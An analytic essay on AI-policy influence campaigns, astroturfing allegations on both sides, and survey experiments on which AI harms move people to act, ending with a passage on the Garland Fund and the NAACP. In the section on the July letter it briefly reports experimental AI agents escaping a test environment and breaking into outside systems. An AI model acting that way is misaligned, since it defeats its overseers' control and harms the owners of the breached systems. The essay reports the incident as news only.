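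OpenAI did not hide its interest in the policy. It had announced its support for the Act in January, and it still lists its work on the Act among its efforts to protect young people. But the groups could not properly decide whether to lend their names to a coalition without knowing who ran it. Journalists could be confused too. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a local television report in which OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as though somebody else had started it.

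This is the clearest front group on either side of the AI policy dispute. Observers can only infer OpenAI's motive. Futurism thinks the company wanted to forestall tougher state laws, and EPIC says OpenAI designed the Act to protect itself. However, the Standard called the coalition's priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so the groups that signed were probably not endorsing anything they opposed. In that respect the coalition was less misleading than the National Wetlands Coalition, which Pfau and colleagues used in their experiment and whose name implied the opposite of what it lobbied for.

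### Build American AI's supporters and influencers

Build American AI was less secretive about its origins. Axios reported its connection to Leading the Future when the group launched in October 2025. By the following February, it claimed 500,000 "grassroots advocates". Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reports that these advocates were calling congressional offices and signing petitions, and that the group wanted a million by the end of May.

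Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in Google and Meta's advertising records that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts that collected people's contact details, or a little over a dollar per supporter. Some adverts told viewers that Congress must act now, yet the letter the group drafted for supporters to send asked legislators to remove unnecessary regulations. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about this.

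Most people on the list are presumably real, so this is closer to professional organising than to astroturfing. "Grassroots" is still the wrong word for a mailing list that a political group built with paid adverts. Transformer compares the operation to Stand With Crypto, a group that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Few of the group's members became effective organisers, but their existence let the industry talk about "crypto voters" instead of crypto executives.

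The group's payments to influencers were more deceptive. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of them because the campaign offered her money to take part, and she described it in WIRED in May. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of her article, lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation, and then marketing agencies offered $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In one suggested script, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to overtake the United States and might obtain her children's personal data. Viewers would think a worried parent had discovered this herself.

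An Instagram creator with 1.4 million followers labelled her post of 1 April as an advert but did not say whose it was. The Insider found that a line about being proud to work with Build American AI had since been added. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* also reports that the posts were labelled as adverts but did not always make the funder clear. Viewers could see that somebody had paid, but not that the money came from allies of American AI companies, which stand to gain from fear of Chinese competitors.

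AI safety groups court influencers as well. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a bootcamp in Berkeley where nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, covered part of the cost. The creators had to post one video a day but could make it about almost anything. This gave them much more freedom than a $5,000 script does, although some of their followers may have known just as little about who was paying.

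#### Tracing the links

In November, Philip Dowdell reported a larger operation in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* For more than a year, over 80 influencers on X had posted links to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, and hardly any mentioned being paid.

Dowdell worked out the probable arrangement from the links. Each link took readers almost instantly through an intermediate address, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, to the article. Many of the final addresses contained a tag naming Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. In an archived copy of its terms, the firm promised to pay creators for "conversions", meaning the clicks, sign-ups or donations it tracked. Some of the articles had probably been paid for too. One site had filed four of its five pieces for these campaigns as sponsored.

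This is good evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts and probably paid for them, but it shows much less about the firm's clients. One post named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the adviser to Innovation Council Action who had called Humans First astroturf. In The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot*, he insists that he never questioned whether conservatives' worries were sincere, only who had built the organisation. It is fair to ask that, and also to ask who paid to circulate his articles.

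Several campaigns supported Nvidia's chip sales to China, but *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reports no conclusive link to the company. Attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" were among the most common themes, so the campaigns can't all be attributed to a single, united AI industry. Three of the promoted articles even took a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

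Advertising under a super PAC's own name differs from hidden sponsorship because voters can look up the donors, but it can still be cynical. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found one advert praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

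### Invented reporters and an invented critic

In April 2026 someone claiming to be a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Calvin forwarded the message to Johnston, who could find no reporter by that name. Chen's supposed employer, The Wire by Acutus, had published 94 articles in under four months without a byline or a named editor.

In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports that Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, classed 69% of the site's articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser was stronger evidence. It contained an editing form with a box for background that the AI should use in writing the story, and a button for generating a draft. Internal records that the site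 exposed showed that, in the median case, 44 seconds passed between the first and last corrections to an article, and publication followed ten seconds later. The site published 42 articles that an automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

Software almost certainly wrote most of Acutus, but it is harder to establish who paid for it. A later summary, *The Influence Machine*, says that more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy and that Johnston traced the operation to political consultancies in Leading the Future's network. One was Targeted Victory, whose Logan Dobson later accused Humans First of using AI-generated protesters.

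Leading the Future replied that it had never heard of Acutus, that a vendor seemed to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the engagement. Because the super PAC concedes that a vendor seems to have used Acutus, the remaining dispute is about what the super PAC knew. Johnston's headline, which says that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" Acutus, goes further than that concession.

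The other case concerns two accounts on X. Lorenz and Johnston link both to Leading the Future in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*. "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and at first posted ordinary jokes. In October, as Build American AI started campaigning, the account switched to mocking people who worry about AI. Its favourite opponent was the second account, "Jonathan Doomer", who said he had quit his job to warn the public and started posting about AI on the day "Doomers are dumb" made the switch.

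Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes a post by the advocacy account Jonathan Doomer that included a picture of an assault rifle. It appeared two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If an industry group was behind the account, it had invented an extremist opponent. Astroturfing usually exaggerates how many people agree with a sponsor, but a fake extremist can make the sponsor's real opponents look dangerous, and those opponents cannot control or expel him.

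The two accounts were probably connected, since their dates match. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that almost the only people who amplified the posts were Jason Kwon of OpenAI and people affiliated with Leading the Future, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto. But dates and reposts alone can't establish who wrote the posts or paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against Leading the Future, states as fact that the super PAC funded the accounts, whereas Lorenz and Johnston use the looser word "linked".

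#### OpenAI's denials

OpenAI told WIRED that it had not funded or supported the super PAC Leading the Future or Build American AI. It wrote in June that it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. Palantir, another company whose executives support the super PAC, also denied funding it.

Obsolete gives several reasons for doubt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated $25 million to the super PAC, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set it up. Build American AI's director also called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI answers that Brockman gave in a personal capacity. The text may have been loose shorthand for his gift. These facts show that senior people at OpenAI helped create and finance the group, but not that anyone at the company approved fake reporters or a fake extremist. Still, Dave Kasten, an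 AI policy strategist in Washington, says that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. Lehane and Brockman are well placed to correct that impression if they object to it.

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is different, because there OpenAI was the sponsor and no super PAC stood in between.

### From the July letter to the "hoax" posts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems. The employees' letter on slowing AI development, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week later. It acknowledged organisational support from two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. Some signatories were blunter than the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)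 quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Johnston reports that the thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Within days, the heads of rival laboratories endorsed ways to pace development.

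Critics responded almost as quickly. Many accounts on X called Coxon's supporters doomers or woke, and linked them to effective altruism. On Monday 14 September President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", blamed "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (The New Republic, *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*). *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he published a burst of such posts that day. Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

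Coxon says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. They quickly amplified his statements, and some of the groups they work for have funders connected to effective altruism. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspects, but doesn't claim to know, that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word.

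Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, mainly because nobody involved seems to have known how far it would spread. His judgement carries some weight because he is not an ally. He thinks human extinction from AI is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he believes Coxon was sincere.

Coxon's critics see a plot to obtain global rules that favour the largest companies. He would be an odd recruit for one, since he had kept training new models after a friend tried to persuade him to stop because the work might be dangerous. Obsolete rejects the theory, arguing that if astroturfing could win 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument that money can't reliably buy so much attention, but a staged event could still catch on by luck. The stronger reply is that almost anyone in his position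 would ask friends and a newspaper to publicise the resignation. It would be astroturfing if a hidden sponsor had paid Coxon to resign or told him what to write, and the help he received is not evidence of either.

### The Stanford Review's network

Two investigations into who was behind these events reached opposite conclusions. Each can be judged by whether it found direction, coordination or only shared belief. Direction requires something like a payment, an instruction or a boss. Coordination requires people to agree beforehand on what to say or when. People who only share a belief may say similar things at the same time without being directed or coordinating.

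The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026) on 29 October. The article alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang argues this by tracing careers, donations and funders.

- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. In 2024 and 2025 he worked as a director of Longview Philanthropy, to which Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had given $17.9 million. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.
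- Steven Adler, who founded Guidelight, gave money to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC. Most of that committee's funding comes from Public First Action, whose main donor Wang takes to be Anthropic.
- Encode lists funders with ties to effective altruism.
- Two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July had accepted donations from Anthropic.

Readers can check most of this, and it is probably accurate. But the last step in the claimed link between Adler and Anthropic is wrong, because Anthropic had forbidden Public First Action to spend its gift on federal elections. Even if the money had mixed, donors to the same committee are not necessarily working together.

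The larger problem is that Wang would probably have found such ties whether or not anyone had planned a campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten leaders of AI safety nonprofits have some connection to effective altruism. The July letter's organisers would certainly have one if the letter was part of a directed effort, but the chance would still be 0.9 if it was not. Finding the connection therefore multiplies the odds of a directed effort by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. An email instructing someone to act, or a grant requiring a letter, would be far stronger evidence.

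Wang also claims both that the effort was premeditated and that its leaders exploited the hacking incident and Coxon's resignation. These claims are hard to reconcile, because nobody at Guidelight could have planned OpenAI's security failure. Campaigners may well have had a letter half written and waited for a good moment, as most competent campaigners on any subject do.

The investigation shows coordination on the letter, but any text signed by over a thousand people needs an organiser, and the letter named the organisations that helped. For Hedley and Adler, it shows a shared background and probably shared beliefs. None of these ties amounts to direction by Anthropic, Coefficient Giving or anyone else.

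### Model Republic's 10,000 tweets

Johnston had published his own investigation a month earlier, on 25 September. He asked whether the backlash against Coxon and his supporters was honest scepticism about well-funded safety groups or a campaign by the AI industry. He used AI tools to search X for keywords, collect more than 10,000 posts and pick out dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

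Every line of attack became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the increase to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and *All-In*, a podcast with White House connections. He also reports that some of the heaviest posters, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties, and that a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

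Counting posts is more systematic than following one person's career, but Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the backlash and then investigated who owned them. His counts therefore show that people close to the industry were very active, but not what share of the backlash they produced. To estimate that share, he would need a random sample of all the posts that attacked AI safety.

The simultaneous rise is also weak evidence of a plan. Coxon's thread gave both opponents and supporters of regulation a reason to post in the same week. A similar search for posts praising him would have found nonprofits with shared funders that all became active on 8 September. An essay on pacing by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably prompted the attacks on METR, as Johnston himself suggests.

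Opponents also had their own reasons, which investors and officials could act on without instructions. Axios notes that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that policymakers feared a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead.

Johnston has better support for his claim that the accusation applies to the accusers as well as their targets, since the critics of funded safety groups included funded groups with an interest in weak regulation. However, Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz posted under their own names, which is advocacy, not astroturfing. He also says some tabloid articles "look as if they may have been planted", but this is a suspicion. His counts are consistent with coordination but don't prove it, and they contain no evidence that anyone directed it.

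His own position deserves the same scrutiny, because the Midas Project favours the regulation that these accounts opposed and belongs to the cluster of groups they were attacking. Model Republic's site links to the Midas Project, but someone who sees the publication quoted elsewhere may take it for an ordinary newspaper.

Dowdell's investigation of Urban Legend suggests a better test. The tracking links are evidence of a commercial arrangement, because people who merely agreed with one another would have no reason to share them. Model Republic now has both sets of posts, so it could check how many of Johnston's accounts used the links and whether they did so in the second week of September. A large overlap would mean that someone had bought part of the backlash. If there were almost none, the simplest explanation would be that the account holders were expressing their own dislike of AI safety.

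### What the episode changed

The clearest measured effect was on attention. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that the importance the public places on AI rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. Many lawmakers also began to call for regulation.

Salience is different from support. Someone can start to care about AI because Coxon frightened them or because Trump told them the fear was a hoax, and either would raise the salience figure. Majorities already wanted rules on AI a year earlier, so there may have been more room for people to start caring about the issue than to change sides. The calls from lawmakers fit PauseAI's view that politicians act when they think voters are watching, though Lambert suspects that many of them were simply joining a rising cause.

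Johnston believes that the backlash is working "in many ways", and points to the White House's posts. The posts show that the charge of a funded conspiracy had reached the White House, but not that the public believed it, and Blue Rose's figure is not about trust in safety groups. Chow and Levin's experiment gives some reason to expect damage, because an accusation of secret backing made people doubt protesters' commitment to their aims. But the accusers in that experiment were intelligence agencies, and Americans who already distrust Trump may react in the opposite way to an accusation from him. A pollster could test for damage by asking people whether they had heard that effective altruists were behind the warnings, who had told them, and how much they trusted AI safety organisations, ideally comparing the answers with a survey from before September.

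## Tests of which AI harms and demands move people

Leicht predicted that people who join a movement over jobs, children or the environment will end up deciding what it asks for. Whether that happens depends on who joins and why. Since 2025 several organisations have tested, mostly to help campaigners, which AI harms make people willing to act. Their results suggest that it would be hard to build a movement around the risk of extinction.

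### Concern, support and action

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Giacomo Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They measured whether people worried about a harm, whether they supported a policy, and whether they would do anything about it. Among those who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject.

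About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign. The researchers then gave people a link to their chosen petition on the public website Change.org, and about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

Legislators need to know how much support a law has to judge whether it would be popular. *UK Compass*, which drew on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation of AI. But an organiser who needs people to come to a meeting learns little from that finding, because most supporters of a policy never do anything for it.

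Battiston and colleagues also wanted to explain why AI had not become a polarising issue. Their political narratives were optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic narrative raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic narrative had more effect on people who had started out hopeful, and the optimistic one on people who had started out gloomy, so opinions moved closer together. The researchers suggest that parties therefore have little reason to campaign on AI, because they look for issues that divide voters. Parties may also be reluctant to take a position while the technology's effects are uncertain.

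The experiment is less discouraging for safety campaigners than its subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, suggests. The researchers report that willingness to sign fell by about 3 points after statements that were not pessimistic, which campaigners who want to restrain AI are unlikely to use. The result is therefore weak evidence that warnings about jobs put people off acting, and weak evidence against Leicht's fear that a jobs campaign could take over a safety movement. The survey was also done before most of the fights over data centres.

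### Which harms people will act on

In March 2026, Social Change Lab more directly tested what makes people willing to act, in a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered harms from surveillance and biased algorithms to extinction. According to the group's own account in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, environmental harm increased people's willingness to act the most and extinction increased it the least. Job loss was the harm people mentioned most often without prompting, but it ranked well below environmental harm on this measure.

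*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports some scores from the trial's mobilisation index, which runs from 0 to 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Since the top score is exactly 100, the index probably measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, a large gap on the index could correspond to a modest gap in what people said they would do, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on extinction.

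Over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This is much better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so we can't tell from it which argument produced the signatures. It is far higher than the 3% who signed on Change.org. The difference may be partly due to the effort of following a link to another website and signing there. People who have just read about a specific harm may also be readier to sign than people who have read a politician's general statement.

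The order in the middle of the ranking is less certain than the top and bottom. If each participant read about one harm, each group had about 315 people, and the trial could reliably detect only differences in signing rates of about 10 percentage points or more. Harms ranked next to each other may therefore be tied. The texts also differed in their writing as well as their topics, so an account of a drained aquifer might beat one of extinction partly because it was more vivid. In a separate experiment with 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that stories about one identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than statistical stories did, because readers found them more vivid.

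Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in Social Change Lab's trial, while fear and anxiety did not predict it. People were also more willing to act on current harms that affected others they felt responsible for. But the trial did not randomly assign participants to feel angry, and those who already cared about an issue may have become angrier when they read about it. Other research on anger is mixed. Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues found that it influenced policy views on subjects such as trade and immigration much more strongly than fear did. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research in which outrage helped petitions spread but did not bring them more signatures, so campaigners who try to anger people could attract attention without gaining many members.

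*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, an earlier study, matches Social Change Lab's results on extinction but not on jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Because the two studies differ on jobs, no single harm has yet been shown to recruit people best. Their agreement on extinction is harder to dismiss, particularly since two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation and would have had good reason to welcome the opposite result.

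### Why extinction does badly, and what might change that

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. First, people avoid reminders of their own death, so a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch their attention and then make them dismiss the subject. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario where AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic to them. Third, they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

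The paper considers an obvious counterexample, the anti-nuclear movement, which mobilised millions of people around a danger of mass death. It explains the difference by pointing out that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many people in 1983 remembered the bombing of their own cities. This is reasonable, but it undermines the first explanation. If fear of death were enough to make people stop paying attention, the pictures should have had that effect. The lack of a precedent for AI seems the more important obstacle, and a precedent could still occur.

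The research firm Engagious was running dial tests when the Hugging Face break-in happened in the summer of 2026. In these tests, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. Engagious tested liberal and conservative men and women in late July, and ran a second round in August. The July script used warnings from the heads of AI companies to argue that people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and that many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, were horrified.

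These were focus groups, so they can't show what share of the public would react the same way. Some of the improvement may also have come from other changes in the August script, which admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and called AI dehumanising instead of saying that it makes people stupid. But the result fits the idea that extinction warnings fail partly because they lack an example, and it suggests that the low scores from earlier tests are not permanent.

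Direct argument can also work on a receptive audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a talk at Harvard and found that their median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject moved most. However, the audience was not much like the public, since they had chosen to attend a talk on existential risk and their median estimate was already 50%. The survey also didn't measure whether they acted on their beliefs afterward.

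#### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Their study covered about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Present harms worried most participants far more in any case, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). These results are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, which campaigners on bias, surveillance and labour have often complained about. If that idea were right, a coalition that warned about both would be undermining its own warnings about present harms.

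This removes one argument against a mixed coalition, but it doesn't show that people who join over a present harm later come to care about extinction, as safety campaigners need them to. Engagious assumed that they might, and wrote its script to move from jobs, children and data centres to the break-in and then to future catastrophe. In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare reportedly raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, perhaps because it showed people how AI might kill on a large scale. Both results come from people who read or heard a complete message in one sitting, but a new member of a data-centre campaign may hear only the first part of the argument for years.

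### After the summer of 2026

All of these tests took place before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Blue Rose Research recorded a jump in the importance people give to AI as a whole, but that measure doesn't compare individual harms, so it doesn't show whether extinction has risen from last place.

People's behaviour gives some indication of which harms move them. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said that after the Hugging Face break-in, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. That is nearly 14 times the rate before the break-in. The same article describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before. She was alarmed by the break-in and Coxon's warning, joined a group called Pull the Plug and helped to disrupt a technology industry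 dinner in London.

So warnings of catastrophe can recruit people when a recent event has made them credible. But 681 volunteers is still few for an exceptional week in a confederation with groups in 17 countries. Truthout reports that Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. Sending an email takes much less commitment than volunteering, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but environmental and local issues still seem to draw far more people.

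The ranking probably changes with the news. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that Social Change Lab saw anger about child safety surge in people's written answers during the worst week of the scandal over users making fake nude images with the chatbot Grok. A test run in the week after Coxon resigned might have ranked extinction higher, and one run a month later might have ranked it near the bottom again. Repeating the trial every few months with the same texts would show whether a change in the ranking lasted.

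Older polls on the subject also need careful reading. The same essay says Seismic found that concern about loss of control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, say it held steady at around 60%. Their paper is the better guide because it comes from people who worked on the survey. If they are right, extinction messages were not driving the public away, and people were about as worried as before but still weren't acting on it.

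### The issues that recruit best ask for something else

On these findings, safety campaigners who lead with extinction will probably recruit few people except after a frightening event. They can recruit many more by leading with data centres, jobs or children, but those recruits will have good reasons to want laws that do little about loss of control.

The problem is clearest with data centres. Truthout cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centres mostly gave environmental reasons. Such opposition can succeed. In 2021 Meta planned a very large data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. Residents, farmers and climate activists fought the plan locally and in the national parliament. Meta gave up the following year, and the Netherlands later restricted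 data centres of that size to two sites. The residents got everything they asked for, but Meta could still train more capable models elsewhere.

Enough local victories against data centres could arguably slow AI development, because frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing power. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centre construction in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. But a ban on data centres would affect hospital records systems as well as AI training, and developers have strong incentives to look for places where nobody objects. Such halts can also be temporary. Ireland's grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts, and the halt lapsed in December 2025.

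Worries about jobs lead to different demands. Battiston and colleagues offered their participants policies that included taxes on robots, more redistribution and better education, as well as limits on big technology companies. Retraining and a higher minimum wage might satisfy a translator who has lost her job, but they would not make an uncontrollable system any less likely. A parent worried about chatbots may want age checks, which a company could introduce without changing its most powerful model.

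Demands already varied widely at the PauseAI and Pull the Plug march in London in February 2026, according to Transformer's report, *'Scream if you want to move slower!' A nascent AI protest coalition*. PauseAI wanted a pause on frontier development, and Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legal force. A musician named Andy suggested licensing legitimate uses of AI and forbidding the rest. Fournes told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. But a citizens' assembly might decide to speed up, and Andy's licences would apply to how people use AI rather than to what laboratories develop.

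#### How far the demands overlap

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from Engagious. Its participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe:

- federal tests of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents at AI laboratories
- a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis
- stronger controls on exports of AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
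- more say for citizens over data centres

At least the first three could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and people liked them for ordinary reasons. Conservatives who distrusted "more regulation" in general were more willing to accept these specific proposals. This somewhat supports PauseAI US's policy of welcoming people with any worry about AI, provided they agree on the solutions.

Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the same hope. They argue that mobilising people around everyday concerns will make AI more important to voters and create demand for structural measures against larger risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the British example of Molly Russell, a teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to harmful online content. The campaign that followed contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the kind of harm involved in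 her death. The essay predicts similar overlap between child safety and frontier AI, in areas such as testing and incident reporting, but describes this as its least proven claim. One weakness of the comparison is that the Act regulates services people use, while a dangerous model might do its damage inside a laboratory before its release.

People can also like a policy in a focus group without insisting on it. If a legislator offers a halt to local data centres but drops the safety tests, members who joined over water bills may accept the deal and stop campaigning. Researchers could test this by asking real campaigners to choose between a series of imaginary bills with different provisions, and seeing which provisions they gave up first. This would test the takeover argument much better than another ranking of harms. It would also show safety groups which partners they could rely on before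 they chose their demands and allies.

### Whether testing messages manufactures opinion

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. After a large British study found that the extinction message had failed, he expected a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment, whatever their merits. He says the public already thinks data centres are much worse for the environment than they are, and compares this belief to exaggerated fears of nuclear power, which he says led to more pollution and millions of early deaths.

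Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made the same charge before that study. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, she accused two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, of testing narratives on people of different ages, sexes and politics to see which best persuaded them that AI would cause extinction. Social Change Lab stated its aims openly when it sought money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. It said it wanted to close a "mobilization gap" between public concern and participation, and to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately.

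Campaigners can reply that testing wording is common practice. Extinction Rebellion UK took part in a randomised experiment that compared urgent commands with polite invitations in Facebook adverts seen by more than 350,000 people (LSE, *New insights on how climate movements can use social media*, 2026). FrameWorks Institute researchers tested ways of talking about AI in two rounds of 50 interviews (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). *Messages, frames and messengers* calls for an AI safety version of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns research on audiences into free advice for climate campaigners. Testing also helps groups avoid wasting donors' money on leaflets that people don't understand.

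This reply is reasonable but limited, because Extinction Rebellion was testing how to invite people to climate events. Whichever advert won, readers learned correctly that the group cared about the climate. A safety group that tests 11 harms and then campaigns on water use because it scored highest is choosing what to appear to care about. If it would lose interest once data centres stopped using water but kept training the same models, it has misled the people it recruited. Ng's test is whether a group holds a consistent position or just promotes whatever will sway people at the moment. That group would fail, but one that objects to both harms and mentions the more popular one first would pass.

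"Manufacture" is still the wrong word for most of this, because residents of Zeewolde were fighting Meta years before Social Change Lab ran its trial, and researchers don't create a worry by measuring it. Ng has a stronger point about what campaigners do next. If they repeat exaggerated claims about data centres because those claims recruit well, they help misinform the public and give their opponents an easy way to discredit everything else they say.

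If a legislator receives a petition against a data centre with ten thousand signatures, it is honest evidence that people don't want the data centre, even if the organisers tested the wording. But a safety group would mislead her if it then told her that ten thousand of her constituents wanted a pause on frontier AI.

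## Earlier movements: funders, drift and single demands

Historians can read private correspondence between campaigners and donors for some older movements, which is rarely possible for AI safety groups. Even so, scholars disagree about the best-known case of funder capture, a grant that the NAACP won in 1930.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The Garland Fund's money came from Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate who in 1920 refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and hand it to a board of left-wing directors. The fund opened in 1922, and one of its first grants helped the NAACP buy newspaper adverts for a federal bill against lynching, which passed the House but not the Senate. In 1923 the NAACP won a Supreme Court case, *Moore v. Dempsey*, for Black men whom an Arkansas court had condemned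 to death in a trial dominated by a mob.

Francis read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 to find out when it turned from racial violence to schools, counting mentions of racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence was mentioned most often every year until 1931, and then education rose sharply. She attributes the change to a decision the Fund made in May 1929. Until then, the Fund had waited for applications, and Garland had told the directors not to use conditions to control their grantees. After the decision, it would pay only for projects that its own directors or committees sponsored.

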